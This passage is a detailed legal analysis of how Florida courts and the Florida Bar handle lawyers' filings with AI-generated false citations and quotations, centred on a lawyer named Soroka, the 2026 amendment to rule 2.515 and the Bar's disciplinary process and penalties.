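Restricting a lawyer's filings would also affect clients who had done nothing wrong, and Florida's judges have tried to avoid that. In *Rangel* they postponed a hearing and allowed a corrected brief to limit the damage to the client. The clients in *Capital Standard* also got a new set of briefs, although they lost the appeal. A pro se litigant has no client, so a court can punish the filer without harming an innocent party.

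Jones's case shows that holding a licence matters more than having legal training. He has presumably studied the rules he is accused of abusing, but he has already been disbarred, so the Bar could do little more to him. The Fourth District treated him like any other pro se litigant.

This arrangement can be harder on people who know less about the law. A lawyer whom a court refers to the Bar can normally keep filing, whereas a litigant who can't afford a lawyer may lose the case because no lawyer will sign their filings. The courts' defence is that they usually warn or threaten first and that a ban often covers only one dispute, though the ban in *Avery* seems to have been broader.

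### What makes a court more severe?

The number of errors explains little about how the courts responded. Three bad citations led to a referral in *Russell*, and so did 46 in *Capital Standard*. The lawyer in *Capital Standard* also had to pay $1,000 for misusing AI, but the judges did not calculate that fine from the number of errors. Rothstein-Youakim cites an Oregon court that charged a lawyer $500 per false citation and $1,000 per false quotation or statement of the law. At the lower rate, 46 errors would have cost $23,000.

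Candour did not prevent a referral either. The lawyer in *Rangel* admitted everything and the one in *JMOR* volunteered extra errors, but both were referred, as was the lawyer whose story about an Ohio case the Fourth District did not believe. A good explanation cannot change the result if judges feel they have no choice. In *Russell*, the judges wrote that they were "compelled" to refer a lawyer who cites imaginary authorities, and the Fourth District quoted that sentence in *JMOR*.

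These are published rulings, and courts are more likely to publish when they want to make an example of someone. A judge who accepts a lawyer's explanation can drop the matter in a short order that few people read, which could explain the silence after *Rodriguez*. So although candour often fails in the published cases, we can't tell from them how often it works.

A bad response can make things worse. In *Doc App v. Leafwell*, a November 2025 ruling summarised by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a federal judge in Florida found sanctions "particularly warranted" because of the lawyer's response, citing its excuses, "defiant tone" and condescension towards opposing counsel. In *Parnell*, the Eleventh Circuit expressed disappointment at the lack of candour. The complaint that Soroka's 82 pages missed the point is similar, although nobody has reported that she was rude.

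Apologizing may reduce a lawyer's fine. Rothstein-Youakim mentions a New York federal judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, less than in many similar cases, partly because the lawyer was honest and regretful. The nearest Florida comparison is between *Rangel* and *Capital Standard*, both in the Second District. The remorseful lawyer paid nothing, while the unapologetic one paid $1,500 plus fees. But the unapologetic lawyer had also ignored a court order and made more mistakes, so only the $500 for his late reply has a single clear cause. The judges wrote that they would have sanctioned him even if he had been sorry.

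Repetition after a warning seems to count for more. In *Capital Standard*, the bank's brief pointed out that two of the cases did not support the argument, and the lawyer answered with fifteen more false citations. The judges in *Rangel* and *Akerlund* also emphasized warnings that the lawyers had ignored or mishandled. But *Akerlund* suggests that repetition does not decide the penalty. Judge Grant called such blatant and repeated misconduct rare, yet the opinion orders no fine or fees, while the lawyer in *Parnell*, with far fewer invented cases, has to pay some of the other side's costs.

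Harm to the other side better explains when courts ordered payment. In *Parnell* the department asked for its fees, and the court allowed those for the work of complaining about the false citations. In *Capital Standard* a bank had paid lawyers to answer a brief full of misused cases. By contrast, the opponent in *Russell* had no lawyer, and nobody appeared for the other side in *JMOR* or *Eclectic Synergy*, so there was little or nothing to reimburse. *Rangel* is an exception, because the county office had lawyers and lost time but got no fees. Harm to the other side also doesn't explain the referrals, which the courts made whether or not an opponent had lost money.

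The penalty may also depend on the date and the court. The Second District only referred lawyers in 2025 but added a fine and fees in August 2026, and it warned that it might be less "gentle" in future. Its judges called $1,500 low by national standards and cited fines of up to $15,000. The Fourth District has apparently stayed with referrals, as in *Eclectic Synergy*, *JMOR* and Soroka's case, and no fine has been reported in any of the three. The lack of a fine in October is therefore only weak evidence that the judges thought Soroka's conduct minor.

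In *JMOR* the Fourth District also called the referral a "sanction", although it left any discipline to the Bar. So a lawyer in this court can face what the judges consider a penalty before anyone has decided whether to discipline them. It is unclear whether the judges called Soroka's referral a sanction.

### What is unusual about Soroka's case

In each of the other lawyers' cases, the trouble began when the court or the opponent could not find a case the lawyer had cited, and the lawyer had to explain. Soroka first got into trouble because judges could not follow her argument and thought it frivolous. By Colliander's account, neither decision against her was based on invented cases.

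The closest match for the September criticism is therefore the July 2026 ruling that Mealey's reports, in which the panel also treated "legal double talk" as a sign of AI. The woman who wrote it was representing herself, and courts make some allowance for amateurs. The Fourth District made no allowance for Soroka, who presents herself as a certified specialist.

Of the rulings involving lawyers, *Eclectic Synergy* is the most similar. That petition also arose from a failed attempt to remove someone from a case, and the judges objected to its frivolous arguments as well as its citations. Its author did not acknowledge using AI. But the petition also cited a Florida decision that did not exist, so the judges had firm evidence from the start.

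*JMOR* better shows how a lawyer can get into trouble without inventing anything. The judges criticised the draft that the lawyer said he had checked, because it ignored decades of decisions against his position. This criticism was about competence and would stand even if every citation in the draft were perfect. Judge Gross joined that ruling about five weeks before he and two colleagues decided Soroka's petition. The judges in Soroka's case applied a similar standard when they wrote in October that no competent lawyer should file such a petition. But anyone can look up the 1979 decision that the *JMOR* lawyer missed, while careful readers might disagree about whether a long argument is confused or just bad.

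Her case became more like the other Florida cases in October, when she admitted the false quotation, but it still differs from them. In *Rangel* and *Russell*, the misquotations appeared alongside an invented case. The sentence about being "compelled" to refer concerns lawyers who cite "imaginary legal authorities", which arguably covers a false passage attributed to a real decision, since the passage itself is imaginary. Her false quotation was also in a trial-court filing, unlike those in *Rangel* and *Russell*.

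In the October decision, the judges also wrote that Soroka appeared to have conceded knowingly making a false claim about the trial judge. The other Florida judges mostly avoided accusing lawyers of dishonesty. They were willing to refer lawyers while assuming, or at least not denying, that the errors were honest. None of those lawyers faced a comparable accusation about the facts of a case. The accusation against Soroka has nothing to do with AI, so if the Bar takes it up, it will be considering a very different question from the one raised by a chatbot's invented citation.

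## Which rules apply, and what can the Florida Bar do after a referral?

Neither Colliander nor Wilkins reports which conduct rules, if any, the Fourth District cited against Soroka, and the Bar would choose its own charges anyway. The rules likely to apply are in chapter 4 of the Rules Regulating The Florida Bar, which the state's Supreme Court enforces against lawyers. Some of them cover carelessness, while others apply only if the lawyer knew that what she told the court was false.

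### The duties in the conduct rules

Rule 4-1.1 requires competence, which means the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation reasonably necessary for the job. The judges' remark that no competent lawyer should file a petition like Soroka's bears directly on this rule. The rule applies however the lawyer drafted the filing, and good intentions are no defence. But good lawyers sometimes file bad petitions, so the Bar would probably want to see the rest of her work in the case before calling her incompetent.

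Rule 4-3.1 forbids lawyers from bringing a proceeding or arguing an issue without a basis in law and fact "that is not frivolous", but it allows good-faith arguments for changing the law. The Fourth District has already called the disqualification motion frivolous. That would help the Bar in a disciplinary case, although Soroka could still contest the point.

Rule 4-3.3, on candour, forbids a lawyer to *knowingly* make a false statement of fact or law to a court, or to leave a material one uncorrected once she knows about it. The code defines knowledge as actual knowledge but allows a decision-maker to infer it from the circumstances. The Fourth District drew such an inference in October about the misspelled names.

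Rule 4-8.4 covers misconduct more generally. Paragraph (c) prohibits dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation, and the Supreme Court requires proof that the lawyer acted deliberately or knowingly. Paragraph (d) prohibits conduct prejudicial to the administration of justice, which is close to the September complaint that abusive filings clog dockets.

Rule 4-8.2(a) may fit the accusation against the trial judge better than any of these. It forbids lawyers from making false statements about a judge's integrity knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. In *Florida Bar v. Ray* (2001), the Florida Supreme Court asked whether the lawyer had an objectively reasonable factual basis for his statements. Under that test, the Bar could rely on the weakness of the transcript and would not have to prove what Soroka believed. Her best answer might be that a disqualification motion has to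 explain why a client fears a judge, and that lawyers would stop filing such motions if they could lose their licences over weak evidence.

| The judges' criticism | Rules it could engage | Must the Bar prove knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Petition that no competent lawyer should file; incomprehensible prose | 4-1.1 | No |
| Frivolous motion and arguments | 4-3.1 | No |
| Burden on the court and the other side | 4-8.4(d) | No |
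| Long false quotation | 4-1.1 | No |
| | 4-3.3 | Yes |
| False claim that the trial judge mocked her | 4-3.3, 4-8.4(c) | Yes |
| | 4-8.2(a) | No, recklessness is enough |

Florida's judges have not always applied the knowledge requirement as strictly as its wording suggests. sunEthics' *Florida*, a digest of rulings on trial conduct, summarises *Russell v. Mells* as holding that a lawyer who cited imaginary authorities violated the duties of competence and candour, and that her lack of intent to mislead was no excuse. But a lawyer who believes a case exists doesn't knowingly misstate the law by citing it. The duty to correct may explain part of this discrepancy, because a lawyer knows about an error after a court points it out. The Second District also had to decide only whether to refer the lawyer, which requires less proof than disciplining her.

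It therefore matters when Soroka learned that her quotation was false and what she did next. Colliander reports that she admitted the error, but not who discovered it or whether she corrected the trial-court filing. If she corrected it promptly, the candour charge is weak and the Bar is left with a charge of carelessness.

### What a signature certifies

Lawyers also make promises to the court each time they sign a filing, under Rule 2.515 of the Florida Rules of General Practice and Judicial Administration. According to the *Hessert* opinion, the rule applies in appeals courts as well as trial courts. Until June 2026, signers represented that they had read the document, that to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief" there were good grounds to support it, and that they were not filing it for delay.

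On 28 May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court added a fourth representation, that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." All seven justices agreed, and the change took effect on 15 June. The court acted on its own motion without asking for comments beforehand, though it accepted them until 11 August.

Anyone who signs and files a document makes the representation by doing so, whether they are a lawyer or a pro se litigant. This includes a lawyer whose paralegal wrote the brief. Nobody has to attach a separate certificate or mention AI.

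The amendment also lets a court impose sanctions for a filing "inconsistent with this representation", after giving the signer notice and a chance to respond. A party can ask for sanctions, or the court can act on its own. The penalties match those in the appellate sanctions rule, which range from a reprimand to contempt or dismissal of the case.

The new representation, about citations, is stricter than the one about good grounds. A lawyer who sincerely but wrongly believed that her argument had good grounds has told the truth about her belief. The representation about citations isn't limited to what she believed, so an honest mistake breaches it. A judge can still take honesty into account, because the rule permits sanctions but does not require them.

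A breach does not automatically violate the Bar's conduct rules. *a positive step* (2026), a blog post about the amendment, points out that the decision left the Rules Regulating The Florida Bar unchanged. The Bar could use a false citation as evidence of incompetence. It could also charge a lawyer under rule 4-3.4(c), but only if she knowingly disobeyed a court's rules.

### An end to local AI disclosure rules

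Chief Justice Carlos Muñiz signed an administrative order on the same day as the amendment. Starting 15 June, it barred courts from requiring filers to disclose AI use or certify the accuracy of their documents, though courts could still warn people about inaccurate filings. Several of Florida's judicial circuits had issued orders imposing such requirements. Muñiz called those orders reasonable but wrote that they had created a "patchwork" of obligations.

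The affected circuits included the Seventeenth, which covers Broward County, where Soroka's divorce case began. Ropes & Gray describe a December 2024 case management order that required lawyers and pro se litigants there to disclose AI use on the face of any filing and to certify that they had checked the content. If the order covered divorce cases, Soroka had to disclose any AI use in filings made before 15 June 2026, but it is not known whether it covered them or whether she used AI in any of those filings.

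Muñiz's order also makes it less clear what the Fourth District could have asked her in September. A standing requirement that every lawyer disclose AI use is clearly no longer allowed. A question to one lawyer about one suspicious filing seems different, because a court deciding on sanctions needs to know what happened. But the order bars disclosure requirements imposed through "other means" as well as local orders, and a lawyer could argue that this covers a demand to list her software. The instruction to respond without AI is easier to defend because it required neither disclosure nor a certificate.

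### Does the citation rule cover Soroka's filings?

The amendment does not apply to anything she filed before 15 June 2026, and Colliander gives no date for the trial-court filing with the false quotation. She probably filed her petition to the Fourth District after 15 June. Its apparent case number, 2026-2262, would mean that the court had already opened more than 2,200 cases that year. Reaching that number by mid-June would have required a rate of about 5,000 cases a year, more than the court normally receives.

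If the false quotation came after 15 June, it also matters whether a real decision with invented words attributed to it is "accurately cited". On a narrow reading, a citation is only the reference that lets a reader find the decision, and that reference may have been correct. On a broader reading, a lawyer who attributes a passage to a decision is citing it for that passage, so the citation is inaccurate if the passage isn't there.

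The broader reading seems better because the justices were responding to plausible but inaccurate AI content in general, and fabricated authorities were only one example. An invented quotation also fits that description. Under the narrow reading, a lawyer could be sanctioned for a wrong page number but not for making up what the court had said, which would be odd.

The main September criticism was not about citations, so the new representation does not cover it. But the amendment's sanctions clause applies to a filing inconsistent with any part of the signer's representation, including the older promise of good grounds. A judge can therefore use it to sanction a frivolous petition even if every citation is correct.

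Even that promise concerns the grounds for a filing rather than its clarity. A lawyer with one good argument buried in eighty pages of bad prose has good grounds, and if she has read all eighty pages and isn't trying to cause delay, she has kept her other promises too. The court could penalise her for the prose only by finding the filing frivolous or relying on her duty of competence.

Florida considered wording that would have fit Soroka's case more closely. According to Florida Bar News' *AI missteps in court filings prompt Florida Bar rules review*, the state's appeals judges asked two Bar committees in February 2024 to look at rule 2.515 and the rule on briefs. Their request came from Mark Klingensmith, then chief judge of the Fourth District, who said he had not yet seen an AI-generated error in his court.

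A subcommittee looked at Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires signers to certify, after a reasonable inquiry, that their legal arguments are not frivolous and that their factual claims have evidentiary support or are likely to get it. A court applying that standard to Soroka could have asked what inquiry she made into the transcript before she accused the trial judge of mockery. Two years later, Florida's Supreme Court chose the narrower text about citations.

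### The Bar's guidance on AI

The Bar's main earlier guidance is Ethics Opinion 24-1, which its Board of Governors approved on 19 January 2024. The opinion allows lawyers to use generative AI, but they remain responsible for the work, must verify it, and should supervise the software much as they would a nonlawyer assistant. They must also protect clients' confidential information and may not bill for hours that AI saved them.

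Ethics opinions are not binding, as Florida Bar News notes, so the Bar would charge a lawyer under the conduct rules and use the opinion to interpret them. The Board also proposed new comments to those rules, and later in 2024 the Supreme Court adopted changes that mention generative AI in the comment on competence. Comments explain the rules but do not add duties.

Soroka would not have violated the opinion just by using AI. If she did use it, the Bar could ask whether she verified the output, whether she put confidential details of the divorce into a chatbot, and how she billed her client. The published accounts don't accuse her of disclosing confidential details or billing improperly.

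### From the referral to a decision

A referral is a complaint from a judge or court, and rule 3-7.18 governs how the Bar disposes of it. Staff lawyers first decide whether the alleged conduct, if proved, would violate a rule. If not, they can close the matter. If it would, the Bar opens an investigation and writes to the lawyer, who normally has 15 days to reply. Failing to reply is itself a violation.

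Staff can then send the case to a grievance committee, a local panel of volunteers that includes nonlawyers. The committee can gather documents and take testimony, using subpoenas if necessary. Somewhat like a grand jury, it decides whether there is probable cause, meaning enough reason to believe that the lawyer committed misconduct that justifies discipline. It can also dismiss the complaint, add a letter of advice, recommend a course, or recommend an admonishment for minor misconduct.

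After a finding of probable cause, the Bar files a formal complaint with the Supreme Court. A referee, usually a trial judge from elsewhere in the state, then holds a trial without a jury. The Bar must prove its charges by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities used in most civil cases but a lower one than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The referee reports on the facts, guilt and a suitable penalty.

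Either side can ask the Supreme Court to review the referee's report. The justices normally accept factual findings supported by enough evidence, but they defer less to the proposed penalty and sometimes impose a harsher one. Many cases never reach this review because the lawyer and the Bar agree on a penalty, which the court then has to approve.

| Stage | Who decides | How the case can end there | What the public can see |
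|---|---|---|---|
| Intake and investigation | Bar staff | Dismissal, sometimes with advice | Usually nothing until the file closes, but the Bar can confirm the status of a case that is already public |
| Grievance committee | Local volunteers | Dismissal, a course, or an admonishment | As above |
| Trial | Referee | The referee only recommends an outcome | The complaint, most of the file and the hearing |
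| Final decision | Florida Supreme Court | Not guilty, or discipline | The ruling, which also appears in the lawyer's record on the Bar's website |

Confidentiality at the early stages binds the Bar but not the lawyer, so Soroka could announce the result herself. If the Bar dismisses the complaint, the file becomes public for a limited time. Journalists can then get the outcome by asking, but the Bar does not have to publicise it. Someone who searches for her name in two years could therefore easily find the referral without learning that the complaint was dismissed.

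A complaint that staff close at intake may end within weeks or a few months, while a contested case that goes to trial and then to the Supreme Court usually takes well over a year and can take several. The Bar can postpone an investigation while related litigation is pending, and could do so here if the divorce is still going on. If Soroka's case reaches the Supreme Court, a final decision before 2028 would be fairly quick.

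### What penalties are possible?

Apart from dismissal, the mildest outcome is a diversion programme, such as a course on legal writing or the use of technology. An admonishment is the lightest formal discipline, followed by a public reprimand. The Supreme Court can also put a lawyer on probation, with conditions such as having another lawyer review her work.

A suspension can last up to three years. A lawyer suspended for 90 days or less returns to practice automatically, but one suspended for longer must first prove that she is fit to return, so a 91-day suspension can keep her from practicing for much longer than 91 days. A disbarred lawyer generally has to wait at least five years and then apply for admission again.

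The choice between these penalties depends heavily on the lawyer's state of mind. Florida's standards for lawyer sanctions usually start with a reprimand if the lawyer was negligent about whether a statement to a court was true, suspension if the lawyer knew it was false and did nothing, and disbarment if the lawyer meant to deceive the court and caused or risked serious harm. A referee then adjusts for circumstances such as earlier discipline, a selfish motive, remorse and experience. Soroka's claim to be a certified specialist could count against her as evidence of experience, and her admission about the quotation could count in her favour.

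On the facts the lawyer admits, a course, an admonishment or a reprimand looks more likely than suspension. That would change if the Bar proved that she had knowingly made a false accusation against the trial judge.

### Florida lawyers already penalised over AI filings

In March 2024 Judge John Steele of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida suspended Thomas Grant Neusom from practising there for a year. This is the clearest example of a Florida lawyer losing the right to practise over an AI-related filing. Ropes & Gray report that Neusom had filed inaccurate and fabricated authorities and that a grievance committee found his answers to questions about them "unprofessional". To return, he had to take courses, get counselling and certify that he had reviewed the conduct rules.

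Neusom's case is closer to Soroka's than most of the others are. According to Florida Bar News, the committee complained that he used inaccurate authorities to support "mostly frivolous legal arguments". It relied on rule 4-1.3, the duty of diligence, which requires no proof of knowledge. Neusom said only that he "may have used artificial intelligence". But his errors included fabricated authorities, while the only fabrication reported in Soroka's case is the false quotation.

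The suspension applied only to the Middle District, since a federal court controls who appears before it but cannot take away a state licence. The district's judges acted quickly, imposing the suspension eight weeks after the committee's findings in January 2024.

Other federal judges in Florida imposed penalties in 2025 that stopped short of suspension. Ropes & Gray's summaries include these:

| Case and date | What the lawyers did | Penalty |
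|---|---|---|
| *Versant Funding*, May 2025 | Cited one non-existent case after using an unfamiliar AI tool | $1,500 fine, the other side's fees for checking the citation, and a course |
| *ByoPlanet*, July 2025 | Filed hallucinated citations in eight related cases | Four cases dismissed, fees, and a duty to attach the order to new cases in the district for two years; referral to the Bar |
| *Dubinin*, November 2025 | Filed non-existent cases and quotations; denied using AI | Case dismissed, fees; two lawyers referred to the Bar |
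| *Doc App*, November 2025 | Cited non-existent cases and was not open about AI use | Fees, a course, and a duty to attach the order to new complaints for two years and send it to the client's chief executive; referral to the Bar |

*Dubinin* may be the most useful of these cases for predicting how an investigation of Soroka could go. The lawyer who signed the brief denied using AI and said that a colleague had drafted it. The judge looked at both lawyers' filings in other cases, found similar problems and concluded that the signer had acted in bad faith. The Bar could check Soroka's other filings in the same way. A second false quotation would make her explanation of human error under time pressure harder to believe, and a long run of accurate briefs would support it.

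Judges imposed the penalties in the table, which took effect without any decision by the Bar. The opinions that refer lawyers to the Bar don't record what it did next, and a dismissal or admonishment may never reach the news. Fifteen months after the *Rangel* referral of August 2025, the result is still not widely reported. This doesn't prove that the Bar took no action, or that the state's Supreme Court has never disciplined anyone over AI.

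### Proving what a lawyer knew

The Bar can pursue a case to the end and lose. On 29 October 2026, Law360 reported that the Supreme Court had ruled for the "sincerely confused" lawyer who had missed a hearing. The Bar must prove its charges by clear and convincing evidence, so a plausible innocent explanation can be enough to defeat a charge even if the justices are not sure it is true.

If the Bar's only evidence that Soroka lied about the trial judge were her claim to have checked every word, a referee could reasonably accept the same defence from her. But that defence could hurt her on a charge of incompetence, because a lawyer who sincerely mistakes typing errors for mockery has shown poor judgment.

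The Bar can also gather evidence in ways the appeals judges could not. A referee can hear testimony from Soroka and others who attended the hearing, and an investigator can ask for her drafts, though she may object that some of them are privileged. The Bar may decide it doesn't need this evidence. A charge based on the admitted quotation and the text of the petition would be much easier to prove than a charge of lying, and the Bar would not have to find out whether she used AI.
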